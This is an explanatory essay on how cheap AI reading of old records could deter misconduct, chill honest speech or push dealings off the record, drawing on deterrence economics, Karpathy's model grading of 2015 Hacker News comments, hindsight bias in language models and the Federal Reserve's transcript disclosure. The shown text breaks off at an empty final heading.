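# How the prospect of future AI review of today's records affects behaviour

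## Why cheap reading of old records could change what people do now

Delayed review means examining a record long after someone made it, often with better tools than existed at the time. Tax audits and reopened criminal cases are familiar examples. Most emails, chats, pieces of code and public statements have never had such a review, because reading them would take more hours than anyone has. AI systems are now removing that limit. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has already had a language model grade ten-year-old forum comments. If people come to expect this kind of reading, they may misbehave less, but they may also say less or stop leaving records.

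Suppose a purchasing manager emails a supplier and agrees to accept an inflated quote in exchange for a free holiday. The email is dated, signed and enough to prove the arrangement, but it sits on the company's server among several million others. A colleague who suspected something could find it in an afternoon, but nobody suspects anything, and nobody will read several million emails without a reason to. The manager is safe only because reading them all would take too much work.

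Suppose that in ten years a company can have a model read every message it still holds. That prospect can affect only the emails a manager there hasn't yet sent, and only if the manager expects the messages to be read.

### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection a record has when it is accessible but takes too much effort to find and read. The term comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about FBI rap sheets, which summarise a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI held them on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group wanted the sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged ties to organised crime and to a corrupt congressman. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose, because arrests and convictions are public events that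 courts usually document.

The government's lawyers replied that the rap sheets had a "practical obscurity" worth keeping, and the Court agreed. The justices saw a "vast difference" between one computerised summary and the same facts that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country. They also gave weight to the passage of time. In an earlier case about Air Force cadets, the Court had recognised a privacy interest in disciplinary findings that the academy had once pinned to 40 bulletin boards but that colleagues might since have forgotten. The justices reasoned that computers preserve information people would otherwise forget, since the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80. They held that the FBI may refuse any outsider's request for a private citizen's rap sheet, whatever the circumstances. They did not extend this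 protection to records of the government's own conduct, which the Freedom of Information Act exists to expose.

The ruling let the FBI withhold its compilation from the requesters, but it did not stop anyone from collecting the same records from the courthouses. That limit mattered little in 1989. Where the records are online and a machine can search them, an outsider can build the compilation without asking the FBI.

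A language model can also infer things that no single record contains. An essay on the blog emptysqua.re describes a government model that works out a harmless private secret from someone's public posts, decides the person is no threat, and alerts nobody. The secret then stays in a file until an analyst chooses to open it. The essay predicts that AI analysis of public data alone would be enough to deter dissent. No measurements support this prediction, but the mechanism is easy to follow: somebody can use an inference made now at any later date.

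### The deterrence calculation

How much any of this should matter to the purchasing manager depends on how people weigh a distant and uncertain penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected utility is higher than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment in money terms, p for the chance of conviction and U for the person's utility. The expected utility of offending is then

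p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

and it falls when either p or f rises. For someone indifferent to risk, U simply counts money, and the offence pays whenever its gain exceeds p × f.

Delayed review needs two additions. The penalty arrives years later, so the person discounts it. And conviction requires a chain of events: the record has to survive, someone has to read it, the reader has to understand what it shows, and somebody has to act on it. The penalty therefore deters the act when

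gain < p × d × S

where S is the size of the penalty, d is the discount for delay, and p is the product of the four chances, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the manager's email has a 0.9 chance of surviving, a 0.01 chance of being read, a 0.5 chance that the reader understands it and a 0.5 chance that the company then acts. Suppose also that the review comes after ten years and that the manager discounts the penalty by a factor of 0.9 for each year, which multiplies it by about 0.35 in total.

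| Situation | Survives | Read | Understood | Acted on | p | p × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers only | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00225 | 0.0008 |
| A machine reads everything | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.078 |
| A machine reads everything, but the manager mostly uses the phone | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

If the holiday is worth 1% of the penalty, the manager accepts it when only humans read the records, even if the penalty would come at once. When a machine reads everything, the expected penalty is nearly eight times the value of the holiday, so accepting it no longer makes sense. If the manager then moves the conversation to the phone, the expected penalty falls to just under 1% of the full penalty, and accepting the holiday is worthwhile again.

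Delay does fairly little to weaken the deterrent here. With p at 0.225, the review would have to be about thirty years away before discounting alone made the holiday worthwhile. The deterrent depends more on other steps. If the company acted on only one in twenty of the cases it understood, instead of one in two, the expected penalty would fall below 1% of S even with perfect reading. Cheap reading directly raises one of the four chances and perhaps a second, since a good model may also understand more, but it does little for the other two.

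Machine reading also lowers the cost of enforcement. In Becker's model, a high probability of conviction (p) is expensive because it takes police, judges and juries, which makes it tempting to catch few offenders and punish them harshly. Becker noted that technologies such as fingerprinting, wiretapping and "computer control" make any given level of enforcement cheaper. With machine reading, an institution that could once afford to check only a few mailboxes, and had to rely on severe penalties, may soon be able to check all of them.

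### Certainty, severity and delay

Criminologists have tested for decades which parts of this calculation affect real behaviour, and they have generally found that certainty matters more than severity. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, argues more specifically that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the harshness of what follows. In one randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail led many people to pay overdue fines. Long sentences had less effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two qualifying convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, but the harm of the added prison years probably far exceeded the benefit. A Florida study looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when adult penalties begin, and found almost none. Tyler (2024), reviewing the literature, also ranks likelihood first, speed second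 and severity last.

The reason certainty should matter more than severity is less settled. In Becker's framework it does so only if offenders like risk, since a rise in p and an equal percentage rise in f change the expected loss by the same amount. Nagin's more practical explanation is that people can lose friends, standing and work just by being arrested, whatever the court later decides. For the manager, having colleagues read the email could similarly be most of the punishment. Nagin also warns that equal changes at different stages, such as arrest and imprisonment, need not deter equally, so the four chances in the formula may be less interchangeable than the arithmetic suggests.

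This gives some reason to think that machine reading will deter people, because reading is the step closest to getting caught. The comparison with policing is limited, though, because people can see a patrol car before they act but can't see a model that will read their mail in 2036. They have to be aware of the risk for it to deter them, and even then they may not change what they do. In a survey that Nagin describes, young men at the age of adult jurisdiction raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign of a change in the offending they reported.

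Delay is the part of the formula with the least evidence. Nagin points out that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since everyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person may sensibly want to get a prison term over with. The best field data come from *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024), which tracked drivers passing automated speed cameras near Prague. When the system started, missing approvals and then a backlog delayed some tickets by up to three months, for reasons unrelated to the drivers. Drivers were 34 to 44% less likely to speed after a ticket went out, and late tickets reduced speeding about as much as prompt ones. The crime scholars whom Dušek and Traxler surveyed had predicted that delay would weaken the effect, though most admitted that they knew of little or no evidence on the matter.

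However, drivers who received their tickets late were 7 to 9% less likely to pay on time. Dušek and Traxler think the drivers took the delay as a sign of a weak enforcement office. Three months is also a much shorter delay than ten years. And these drivers changed their behaviour after receiving a ticket, whereas someone writing an email today would have only the announcement of a review to deter them until the first review took place.

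*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) tested anticipation more directly. Subjects guessed cards for money and could sometimes cheat by looking. Cheaters had a 25% chance of being caught, which brought a fine and a one-round suspension. The experimenters varied when cheaters learned whether they had been caught and when they were punished. Cheating was low when both the news and the punishment came immediately, and about equally low when both came late. It was higher when only one was delayed. Simple discounting predicts a different pattern, in which later punishment deters less. The proposed explanation is dread, the unpleasantness of not knowing. If dread works on the scale of years, a ten-year discount of 0.35 is too pessimistic. But the delays in this game lasted only a couple of rounds, and people may well get used to a threat that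 lasts a decade.

Some evidence suggests that S also grows with time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Doing Time* describes work by Timothy Kundro and colleagues on felony sentences in Cook County, Illinois, and on misconduct findings against New York police officers. In both, punishments tended to be harsher when more time had passed. In an experiment, people who read about a shoplifter recommended about 10 months in prison if the police made the arrest within a day, and just over 12 months if it took 30 days. They seemed to see the delay as an injustice that needed correcting. Kundro doubts that this would hold for a 50-year-old act that society no longer condemns. People who write things down have more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which an act that seemed fine at the time shocks later readers.

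### False positives

Innocent people also run a risk, which the discussion so far has left out. A machine that reads several million emails will misread some of them, and may flag an innocent record as misconduct. Such a false positive harms the person it names and also weakens deterrence, because people compare the risk of being flagged if they offend with the risk of being flagged if they behave well.

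Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, give a simple example. A guilty person faces a 0.5 chance of a $50 fine, an expected cost of $25, so the fine deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from crime. If innocent people face a 0.1 chance of the same fine, honesty costs them $5 on average. Crime then costs only $20 more than honesty, and everyone who would gain between $20 and $25 switches to crime. In general, the gain below which people are deterred is (1 − ε₁ − ε₂) × s, where s is the sanction, ε₁ is the chance that a guilty person escapes and ε₂ is the chance that an innocent person is punished, so equal increases in ε₁ and ε₂ reduce deterrence equally.

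The economist Henrik Lando objected that this fails for mistakes of identity, where a crime happened but the authorities blame the wrong person. Criminals can also be wrongly blamed for other people's crimes, so the extra risk is the same whether or not someone commits a crime, and it cancels out. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that each such mistake lets the real culprit go. In their example, the guilty person's chance of rightful conviction falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the threshold returns to $20. A model reading an archive could make both kinds of mistake. It may take a joke about bribery for a real bribe, or blame the wrong user of a shared account for a bribe that did happen.

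For delayed review, p in the deterrence formula should therefore be the guilty person's chance of punishment minus the innocent person's. If a sloppy reviewer punished innocent managers with a chance of 0.2, against 0.225 for guilty ones, the gap would be 0.025 and the crooked holiday would again be worth taking. An institution could therefore read every record and punish many people, yet deter almost nobody, if it punished the innocent nearly as often as the guilty.

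In a laboratory experiment reported in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found that punishment deters less when it misses the guilty or falls on the innocent. Italian students could take €10 from a stranger and risk a €10 fine. When punishment was certain and accurate, so that theft gained them nothing, 29.2% stole. This rose to 81.3% when half the thieves escaped, and to 86.5% when half of the honest students were fined anyway. Error rates of one half are probably far higher than a real reviewer's, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. Rizzolli and Stanca also mention a counterargument from the economist Isaac Ehrlich that onlookers who cannot tell a wrongful conviction from a rightful one may conclude that more offenders get caught. That could hold for a while, but it depends on the mistakes staying hidden, and colleagues of a wrongly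 accused person often know that the accusation is false.

### Why a later reviewer would punish anyone

Suppose the company finds the manager's email in ten years. By then the money is gone and the manager may have left. An investigation would bring legal fees and some embarrassment, and the threat of punishment could only have helped while the manager was deciding what to do. A company that only looks ahead therefore has good reason to drop the matter, and a manager who can foresee this has little to fear. Economists call this time inconsistency. Cheaper reading does not solve it, because a model can lower the cost of finding the email but not the cost of the dispute that follows.

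The later reviewer needs a reason to act. A law can provide one by obliging a regulator to pursue what it finds, as long as the time limit for bringing a case has not run out. Reputation can provide one when the reviewer will face the same situation again, because this year's staff are watching what happens to the staff of ten years ago. The institution can also commit itself in advance, for example with a contract that lets it reclaim old bonuses.

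A desire for retribution may also help. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports experiments in which people spent their own money to punish someone who had treated a third person unfairly. They did so even when the punishment was hidden, though less often, and in those cases the link between unfairness and the amount they spent was statistically borderline. Bystanders were also less willing to punish than victims were. A stranger reading an old archive is at most a bystander, so retribution seems a weak basis for a policy.

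*On the perils of commitment to punishment when criminals are strategic* analyses offenders whom the authorities can identify at once but cannot catch until later. A commitment to punish them whatever they do in the meantime can make them behave worse if the commitment is not fully binding. Something similar could happen with archives. A person who already has a damning email on file and hears that a review is coming gains nothing from behaving well now and has a strong motive to get the archive deleted.

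### Deterrence, chilling effects and off-record shifts

People who expect a later reader can respond in three ways that are easy to confuse. If the manager turns down the holiday because of the expected penalty, that is deterrence. If the manager takes the holiday but arranges it by phone, that is an off-record shift, in which the misconduct continues but the conversation leaves no lasting record. A chilling effect occurs when someone with nothing to hide holds back. For example, an engineer might decide not to write that a product might be unsafe, for fear of how the sentence will look in a lawsuit ten years later, and the company loses a warning.

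A much smaller risk of punishment is enough to discourage innocent acts than to deter wrongdoing. Suppose an innocent email has a 1% chance of bringing down the full penalty. The gap between guilty and innocent shrinks only from 0.225 to 0.215, so the manager's calculation hardly changes. But the engineer gains very little personally from writing the warning, perhaps 0.001S, while the expected penalty after ten years of discounting is about 0.0035S, so the engineer keeps quiet. A reviewer can therefore be accurate enough to deter bribery and still silence innocent people. Rizzolli and Stanca note the same problem in the literature on courts, where errors discourage people from socially useful activities.

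People kept dealings off the record long before email. Becker observed that people prefer cash to cheques in illegal dealings because cash leaves no record, and used this to explain why the ratio of American currency to consumer spending rose from 0.05 in 1929 to 0.08 in 1965, despite the spread of credit cards. Staff at some companies use self-deleting chat messages for the same reason. But people who leave no records also have nothing to remind them of what they agreed, and this probably keeps a good deal of business in writing.

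All of these responses leave fewer emails that look bad in the archive. A company that announced machine review and then found half as many suspicious messages would not know whether it had stopped the bribes, moved them to the phone or made its engineers afraid to write anything that might look bad. It would need evidence from outside the archive, such as whether the prices it pays its suppliers had fallen.

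## Ten-year-old forum comments graded by a language model

Anyone can download a public forum, whereas only the company can search the purchasing manager's emails. Hacker News, where programmers and startup founders post links and argue about them, still has its decade-old discussions at their original addresses. In December 2025, Karpathy had a language model grade the comments from a month of those discussions.

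Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, got the idea from a thread about a Hacker News front page that Google's Gemini 3 had generated for ten years in the future. One commenter replied with a link to the real front page from December 2015. Karpathy began reading the old discussions and mentally grading how well people had predicted the next ten years. He then pasted one thread into ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking and found that it graded the comments better and in more detail than he had.

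The full version took about three hours to build, with Claude Opus 4.5 writing the code. The program fetched the 30 front-page articles for each of the 31 days of December 2015, 930 threads in all. It put each article and its comments into a prompt that asked the model, with the benefit of hindsight, to summarise the discussion, research what happened later, pick the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, give individual commenters a letter grade, and score the thread from 0 to 10 for how interesting it was in retrospect. The grades came in a fixed format so that the program could average them for each account. Karpathy notes in *HN Time Capsule* (2025) that the model could look things up in a web browser. The whole run cost about $58, or six cents a thread, and took around an hour.

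Karpathy argues that people often rely on "security by obscurity", assuming that nobody will ever go through what they leave behind. If intelligence becomes almost free, he says, somebody will be able to reconstruct and scrutinise all of it. He had already tweeted advice on how to behave now: "Be good, future LLMs are watching." The run supports his point about cost. It doesn't test whether the grades are right, or whether anyone acts differently because of them, since the commenters of 2015 didn't know they would be graded.

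### How good the grades are

Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* ranks the commenters by grade point average and gives a reason for each grade. The top account averaged 3.83 over 25 grades. Some of these rewarded correct predictions, such as that JavaScript would remain the main language in browsers. But many grades in the ranking went to comments that contained no predictions. The fourth-place user had only four grades, including an A for accurately describing how an American general stripped the gun turrets from bombers. Another user earned a B+ for recommending *Still Alice*, a story about Alzheimer's disease.

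Karpathy joined the Hacker News discussion of the project and agreed that the model too often graded comments for being good or bad in general. The model also recognised many of the usernames, and he thought this biased its grades a little. One reader proposed rerunning everything with the usernames shuffled, which would measure that bias for another $58.

Other readers compared the grades with the original comments. In 2015 one commenter wrote that they would love to see Apple's programming language Swift on more platforms, and that it could become a serious competitor to JavaScript. The model quoted only the claim about JavaScript, treated it as a failed forecast and gave a C-. Another commenter asked why an ordinary blog would need encryption, then added an update thanking people for raising points they hadn't considered. The model gave that commenter an F for dismissing the case for encryption,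 though the grade may also have covered other comments in the thread.

Some grades hold up well. One 2015 commenter expected the virtual-reality company Oculus to do better in the long run than the smartwatch maker Pebble. Pebble shut down about a year later, while Oculus became the basis of Meta's virtual-reality business. But readers each checked a handful of examples, and Karpathy published no error rate. Researchers have estimated error rates for AI tools that check scientific papers, and someone could estimate one here by having people grade a random sample of comments without seeing the model's marks.

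In the deterrence formula, the grading run brought the chance of a comment being read close to 1, although at least one thread, about babies born with brain damage in Brazil, has no analysis. The chance that the model interprets a comment correctly is unknown, and the only penalty was a bad grade on a website.

### What people said they would do

The same discussion contains a little evidence about behaviour. One user planned to remove a lot of files from cloud drives "just in case" and worried that online talk would become blander. Another had used a model at home to sort more than 65,000 emails, at first meaning to delete the junk, but now thought it safer to move the personal messages from Gmail to a private computer and leave the newsletters and receipts with Google. Both plans would keep records away from a future AI reader without changing the user's conduct, which is not what Karpathy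 meant by being good. Other users liked the idea of watching people, and perhaps of being watched, and wanted a browser extension that would show everyone's score.

These are a few people's stated intentions on the day they heard the news. A better test would be fairly easy, because the archive is public. A researcher could compare the comments of graded users and similar ungraded users before and after December 2025. If grading makes people cautious, the graded users should make fewer predictions afterwards, or hedge them more.

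It is also unclear what a future AI reviewer would grade as good. One critic in the discussion thought the model had mostly rewarded opinions that matched its own, which tend to be the common ones. Another user noticed that the boring comments had aged best. Someone who wanted a high grade in 2035 might therefore do well to express only widely held opinions.

### Reliability tracking

Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle advanced AI, outlines a more careful system for public figures in *Design Sketches* (2025). The targets include pundits who make bold predictions, get them wrong and make new ones, and politicians whose promises voters forget. A browser widget would show how reliable a person's past statements have been and warn readers about people with bad records.

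The system would collect the person's public statements in a database, extract and date specific claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against what the person delivered and when. The system would combine the scores into a separate rating for each type of claim, and readers could inspect the method. It might also show that an executive is reliable about one subject but always overpromises on another. Sorting the claims first would fix much of the trouble in Karpathy's run, because the remark about bombers would be treated as a factual claim instead of a prediction.

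Forethought expects grading each claim to take thousands of tokens, the word fragments vendors charge for. A meaningful record would need between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims, though the system could grade only a sample from longer records. Rating one person would therefore cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. That may be too much for one reader, but it is cheap if thousands of readers share the result.

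Vague claims are harder to grade. Forethought's best guess is to average the scores of the plausible interpretations, weighted by how likely each one is. If a minister promises that a reform will help families, the model might put a weight of 0.7 on a weak reading that came true and 0.3 on a strong reading that didn't, and the promise would score 0.7. That seems fair for a single promise, but a minister who understood the system would make sure that every promise had a weak reading. For disputed facts, Forethought would either let readers choose which sources to trust or mark the claim as controversial. Letting readers choose could easily leave each political camp with its own ratings.

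People could also improve their ratings by deleting whatever had aged badly. Forethought would track who deletes things, but this only works if somebody saved a copy first, and it would also count against people who delete old posts for privacy. Forethought would also track who makes interesting claims, to avoid rewarding dullness.

Several Hacker News users suggested a more exact method, which gives more credit to predictions that seemed less likely at the time. One way to do this is with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If most people gave an event a 10% chance, one commenter gave it 60%, and it happened, most people would score 0.81 and the commenter 0.16.

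| Result | Crowd's score | Commenter's score | Commenter's gain over the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.81 | 0.16 | +0.65 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.36 | −0.35 |

Predicting that the sun will rise scores zero here, because everyone else predicted it too. A bold prediction improves the expected score only if it is justified. If the true chance was 60%, the commenter gains 0.25 on average, and if it was 10%, the commenter loses 0.25. However, people rarely attach a probability to a speech or a forum comment, so the model would have to estimate how confident the speaker was and what everyone else thought at the time.

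Forethought considers the social problems bigger than the technical ones. People with poor ratings have an incentive to attack the tracker, set up a rival one or sue. To deal with lawsuits, Forethought proposes making the tracker's method transparent and stating clearly that its ratings are only the method's output. It is unclear whether that would satisfy a court.

A few small trackers already exist. Elsewhere in the Hacker News discussion, a user called dschnurr said they had built one from old episodes of the *All-In* podcast the week before Karpathy's post. Someone else extended Karpathy's code to a longer period to see which stocks the commenters would have picked. The picks were AI and the makers of the new weight-loss drugs, which were already popular, and the user saw little money to be made from them. Nobody seems to have measured whether a rating changes what the rated people say,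 so the idea that tracking would make pundits more honest is a guess. It also depends on enough of their audience looking at the ratings.

### Writing more because machines will read it

Some people respond to the prospect of AI readers by publishing more. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, admits that models can identify anonymous authors but considers silence worse. Developers train models on public text, so people who write nothing leave their knowledge and values out of the models that everyone will use. Gwern would pay to have gwern.net included in training data, and uploads code with long explanations to make future models better at the work Gwern needs. Current models apparently have a "Gwern" persona that acts as a mentor. Janus, another pseudonymous writer on language models, traces it to Gwern's early essays on GPT-3.

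Gwern thinks other people are going quiet because the threats are immediate and the payoff comes later. As with a delayed penalty in deterrence, a writer who heavily discounts the future will give this reward little weight. If cautious people withdraw and those who expect to be read kindly write more, the archive available to later models will probably give a distorted picture of what people thought in the 2020s.

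A reply by RobertM, *Don’t write for LLMs, just record everything*, disputes most of the claimed benefits of writing for LLMs. Some people hope that their writing will help a superintelligence preserve them or their values. RobertM argues that this could matter only if the superintelligence is friendly to humans, arrives after the writer has died, and finds no preserved brain to work from. If it arrived sooner, people would stop dying anyway, and if it were hostile, a few essays in its training data would hardly help.

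RobertM finds the everyday benefits more plausible but thinks a beginner is now too far behind established writers to shape a model's habits. In RobertM's view, it is easier to write down what you know and give it to an existing model. It would be better still to record everything you do on your computer, including keystrokes and frequent screenshots. A model could then search the recordings to recover the details of a meeting or remind you what you had promised to finish that day. RobertM once talked through a software project with a colleague for an hour and gave the transcript to a coding model, which produced a plan much faster and more accurately than typing it all up would have.

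This gives much of the benefit without publishing anything, but it still creates a record. RobertM mentions that such a computer is a more attractive target for hackers, and that people might record evidence of their own crimes. They might also record evidence of other people's. For example, the purchasing manager's switch to the phone would do little good if the supplier recorded every call to remember what was agreed.

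### Hindsight and outcome bias

Even a model that interpreted every comment correctly could grade people unfairly, because it has information about how things turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Those who were told the result judged it to have been more likely than the others did. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites later work in which this hindsight bias persisted even when experimenters told people to overcome it.

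Outcome bias is closely related. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their results. In one case, a surgeon operated on a heart patient despite a small risk of death, and the patient either recovered or died. The students knew everything relevant that the surgeon had known, yet they rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient lived. The first experiment had only 20 subjects, each of whom saw both results. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people, showed each person only one result, and found the bias again. Their version is closer to a real review, in which the reviewer sees only what happened.

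In Karpathy's run, the model gave an F to a commenter who had mentioned StartSSL and WoSign in December 2015 and linked to a test in support. Both companies gave websites free security certificates, and browser makers later stopped trusting them. The F is reasonable as a grade for how well the recommendation aged, but it is a poor measure of the commenter's judgment, because they had no way of knowing what would happen. Another user recommended the same two companies in a longer analysis and still got an A, with a small deduction.

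Language models show these biases on some tests but not others. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely everyday events were. In separate sessions, Jhang told them what had happened and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower probabilities when they knew the result, which is the opposite of hindsight bias. They may have been overcorrecting. When Jhang dropped the instruction to set the result aside, Sonnet's answers rose by about four percentage points.

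Those models had learned the result from the prompt. A model grading old forum comments already knows from training much of what happened next, and that knowledge seems harder to set aside. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. If the models could do this, they would score no better on events they had seen in training than on events that happened after it. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitics and elections, perhaps because the press covers those events so heavily.

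The reasoning models in that study included GPT-5.1, the one Karpathy used. As a group, they had a larger remaining gap than the other models, even though information from after the cutoff almost never appeared in their written reasoning. Someone checking a model's explanation for signs of hindsight would therefore probably find none. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

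*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied AI agents that write lessons for themselves after each task. A scripted agent sensibly picked the more reliable of two tools, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this, and a fresh copy of the model read the lesson along with a log showing which tool was better. The copies chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note. Most of the effect came from cases where the log contained no statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have signalled a lasting fault. Six of the 11 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, clearly showed the effect, while the Claude and GPT models showed little or none.

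In that experiment, the standard instruction after a failure was to draw lessons from it. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction for successes and failures and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change, the error rate fell to 3.1%. Karpathy prompted the model for a "most wrong" comment in every thread, including any in which nobody was wrong.

A more reliable remedy is to keep the information from the model. Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, as if it didn't know their race and gender. This instruction moved its answers further from the ones it gave when that information was missing. Passing a redacted version to a fresh copy of the model worked much better. A company could do the same with old emails by removing names and any mention of what happened next, and asking only whether the decision made sense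 at the time. This would be harder for Hacker News comments, because redaction can't remove what the model learned in training about Swift or StartSSL. Avoiding that knowledge would take a model trained only on text from before 2016.

### How long an old record should count

A fair and accurate grade of an old comment can still be out of date. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, 2027) argues that permanent records make forgiveness harder even when everything in them is true. It mainly discusses criminal records, but one of its examples also applies to forums: "This person said X in 2008" easily becomes a claim about what the person believes today.

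Hegel described a "hard heart" that treats a deed as the whole truth about the person who did it. Hannah Arendt worried that, since nobody can undo an action, people would remain bound to a single deed forever unless others could forgive them. Predictive software can combine these two dangers. It may classify someone as dangerous because of an old conviction. The classification then affects bail, jobs and housing, which can produce more records that seem to confirm it.

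Fenwick and colleagues propose a "right to remain unfinished". Institutions would have to give older records less weight, and people could ask for a new assessment even if the old record was accurate. Conclusions drawn from a record, such as a high-risk label, would expire unless someone renewed them. For some decisions, the law would forbid using a record after a certain time, but the record would stay in the archive. These limits would restore some of the practical obscurity that paper files once had. Software has an advantage over a judge, who can't be made to forget, because a programmer can make a classification expire.

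One objection to forgiveness is that powerful people would want it too. Fenwick and colleagues accept that exposure is sometimes necessary and that nobody should use forgiveness to silence victims. A reliability tracker for politicians has to count their old promises. But it could give more weight to a promise from last year than to one from 2008, which is probably weaker evidence of how the politician behaves now.

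Reducing the weight of old records also reduces deterrence, though it may help innocent people more than guilty ones. In the earlier example, the manager faced about 7.5% of the full penalty for a holiday worth 1%, and the engineer faced about 0.35% for a warning worth 0.1%. If the company cut all penalties for ten-year-old records to a quarter, the manager would face about 1.9% and still turn down the holiday, while the engineer would face about 0.09% and write the warning. With these invented numbers, reducing penalties to anywhere between roughly 14% and 28% of their original level has both effects. The engineer would stay silent if penalties were higher than that, and the manager would take the holiday if they were lower.

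## Federal Reserve officials who learned their words would be published

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, could adapt to the prospect of review, unlike the Hacker News commenters of 2015, who knew nothing about theirs. In October 1993 most members learned that staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had kept near-verbatim transcripts of their meetings for 17 years. Within weeks they agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and they expected the same for future ones. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said when they expected publication.

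### How the transcripts came to light

*A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016) traces the transcripts to a lawsuit. Until 1976 the Fed wrote a detailed memorandum of each meeting, including who had argued what, and released it after five years. A law student sued for faster access and won in the district court, and the committee stopped writing the memoranda. The shorter record that replaced them relied on phrases such as "a number of members felt". But Arthur Burns, the chairman, thought the Fed might have to produce the memoranda after all, so he told staff to keep the rough transcripts they typed from the meeting tapes. A senior official later sought permission to destroy them, but nobody would give it because the scandal over President Nixon's tapes had made destroying government recordings look suspicious.

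Some governors had probably known about the transcripts for years. Other members believed that staff recorded over the tapes and kept nothing else. One participant recalled in Forbes having assumed that the microphones in the table were for amplification.

The secret of the transcripts came out because Henry Gonzalez, a Texas congressman who wanted the meetings videotaped, asked every committee member what records existed. Alan Greenspan, by then the chairman, explained the transcripts to his colleagues on a conference call on 15 October and mentioned them to Congress four days later. They became front-page news only after Gonzalez accused the Fed of "a code of silence".

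The committee had few options. The transcripts were federal records, so the National Archives had a say in whether the Fed could destroy them, and Gonzalez could subpoena them. Members chose a five-year delay before publication mainly because they thought it was the longest the Justice Department would defend. Governor Lawrence Lindsey, who called five years his "26th choice", thought it unfair to change the rules after people had spoken.

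They also discussed switching off the recorder. Greenspan advised against doing so then, and the president of the Minneapolis Fed pointed out that it would make the Fed look less open. The committee kept recording and in early 1995 formally extended the five-year rule to future meetings.

The Federal Reserve case is close to a natural experiment on delayed review. Outside pressure led to the change, which surprised most of the officials it affected. Researchers also have a record of how officials spoke before they knew their words would be published. Such records are rare because when people believe no one is recording them, usually no one is. A remark that the public will read in 1999 can't move the markets in 1994, so the main remaining reason for an official to speak differently is reputation.

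### The career-concern model

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses economists' models of career concerns to predict how officials will act when they know their words will be published. In these models, committee members care what outsiders think of their expertise, either because it affects their next job or because they like being seen as experts. This gives them a reason to prepare more and, in many cases, to avoid standing out.

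The case for more preparation comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. Outsiders estimate a person's ability by combining what they already know with each new performance. In a simplified version, they give the new performance a weight of h / (k + h), where h is how precisely they can observe it and k is how precisely they already know the person's ability. Suppose publication raises h from 0.25 to 1. For a newcomer with a k of 1, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5. For a veteran with a k of 9, it rises from about 0.03 to 0.1. Both have more reason to study the data before a meeting, but the increase is much larger for the newcomer.

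*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses a model to show why committee members might conform. In the model, smart members always read the economy correctly and the others guess. Suppose a committee has two members, each with a 50% chance of being smart. Two smart members never disagree, so an outsider who hears the members agree should raise their estimate of the chance that each is smart to 60%. If the members disagree, the outsider should lower it to 33%. The outsider can make this judgment without knowing who was right, which is often hard to tell with interest rates even years later. Members who want to look competent therefore do better to hide their disagreements.

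Other models predict that people who know how good they are may exaggerate their differences to look confident, rather than conform. Hansen and colleagues expect newcomers to be less sure of their own ability and therefore to conform. A former president of the St. Louis Fed had similarly observed that a young Reserve Bank president with a career to make and a family to feed opposes the governors more gently.

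### What changed in the meetings

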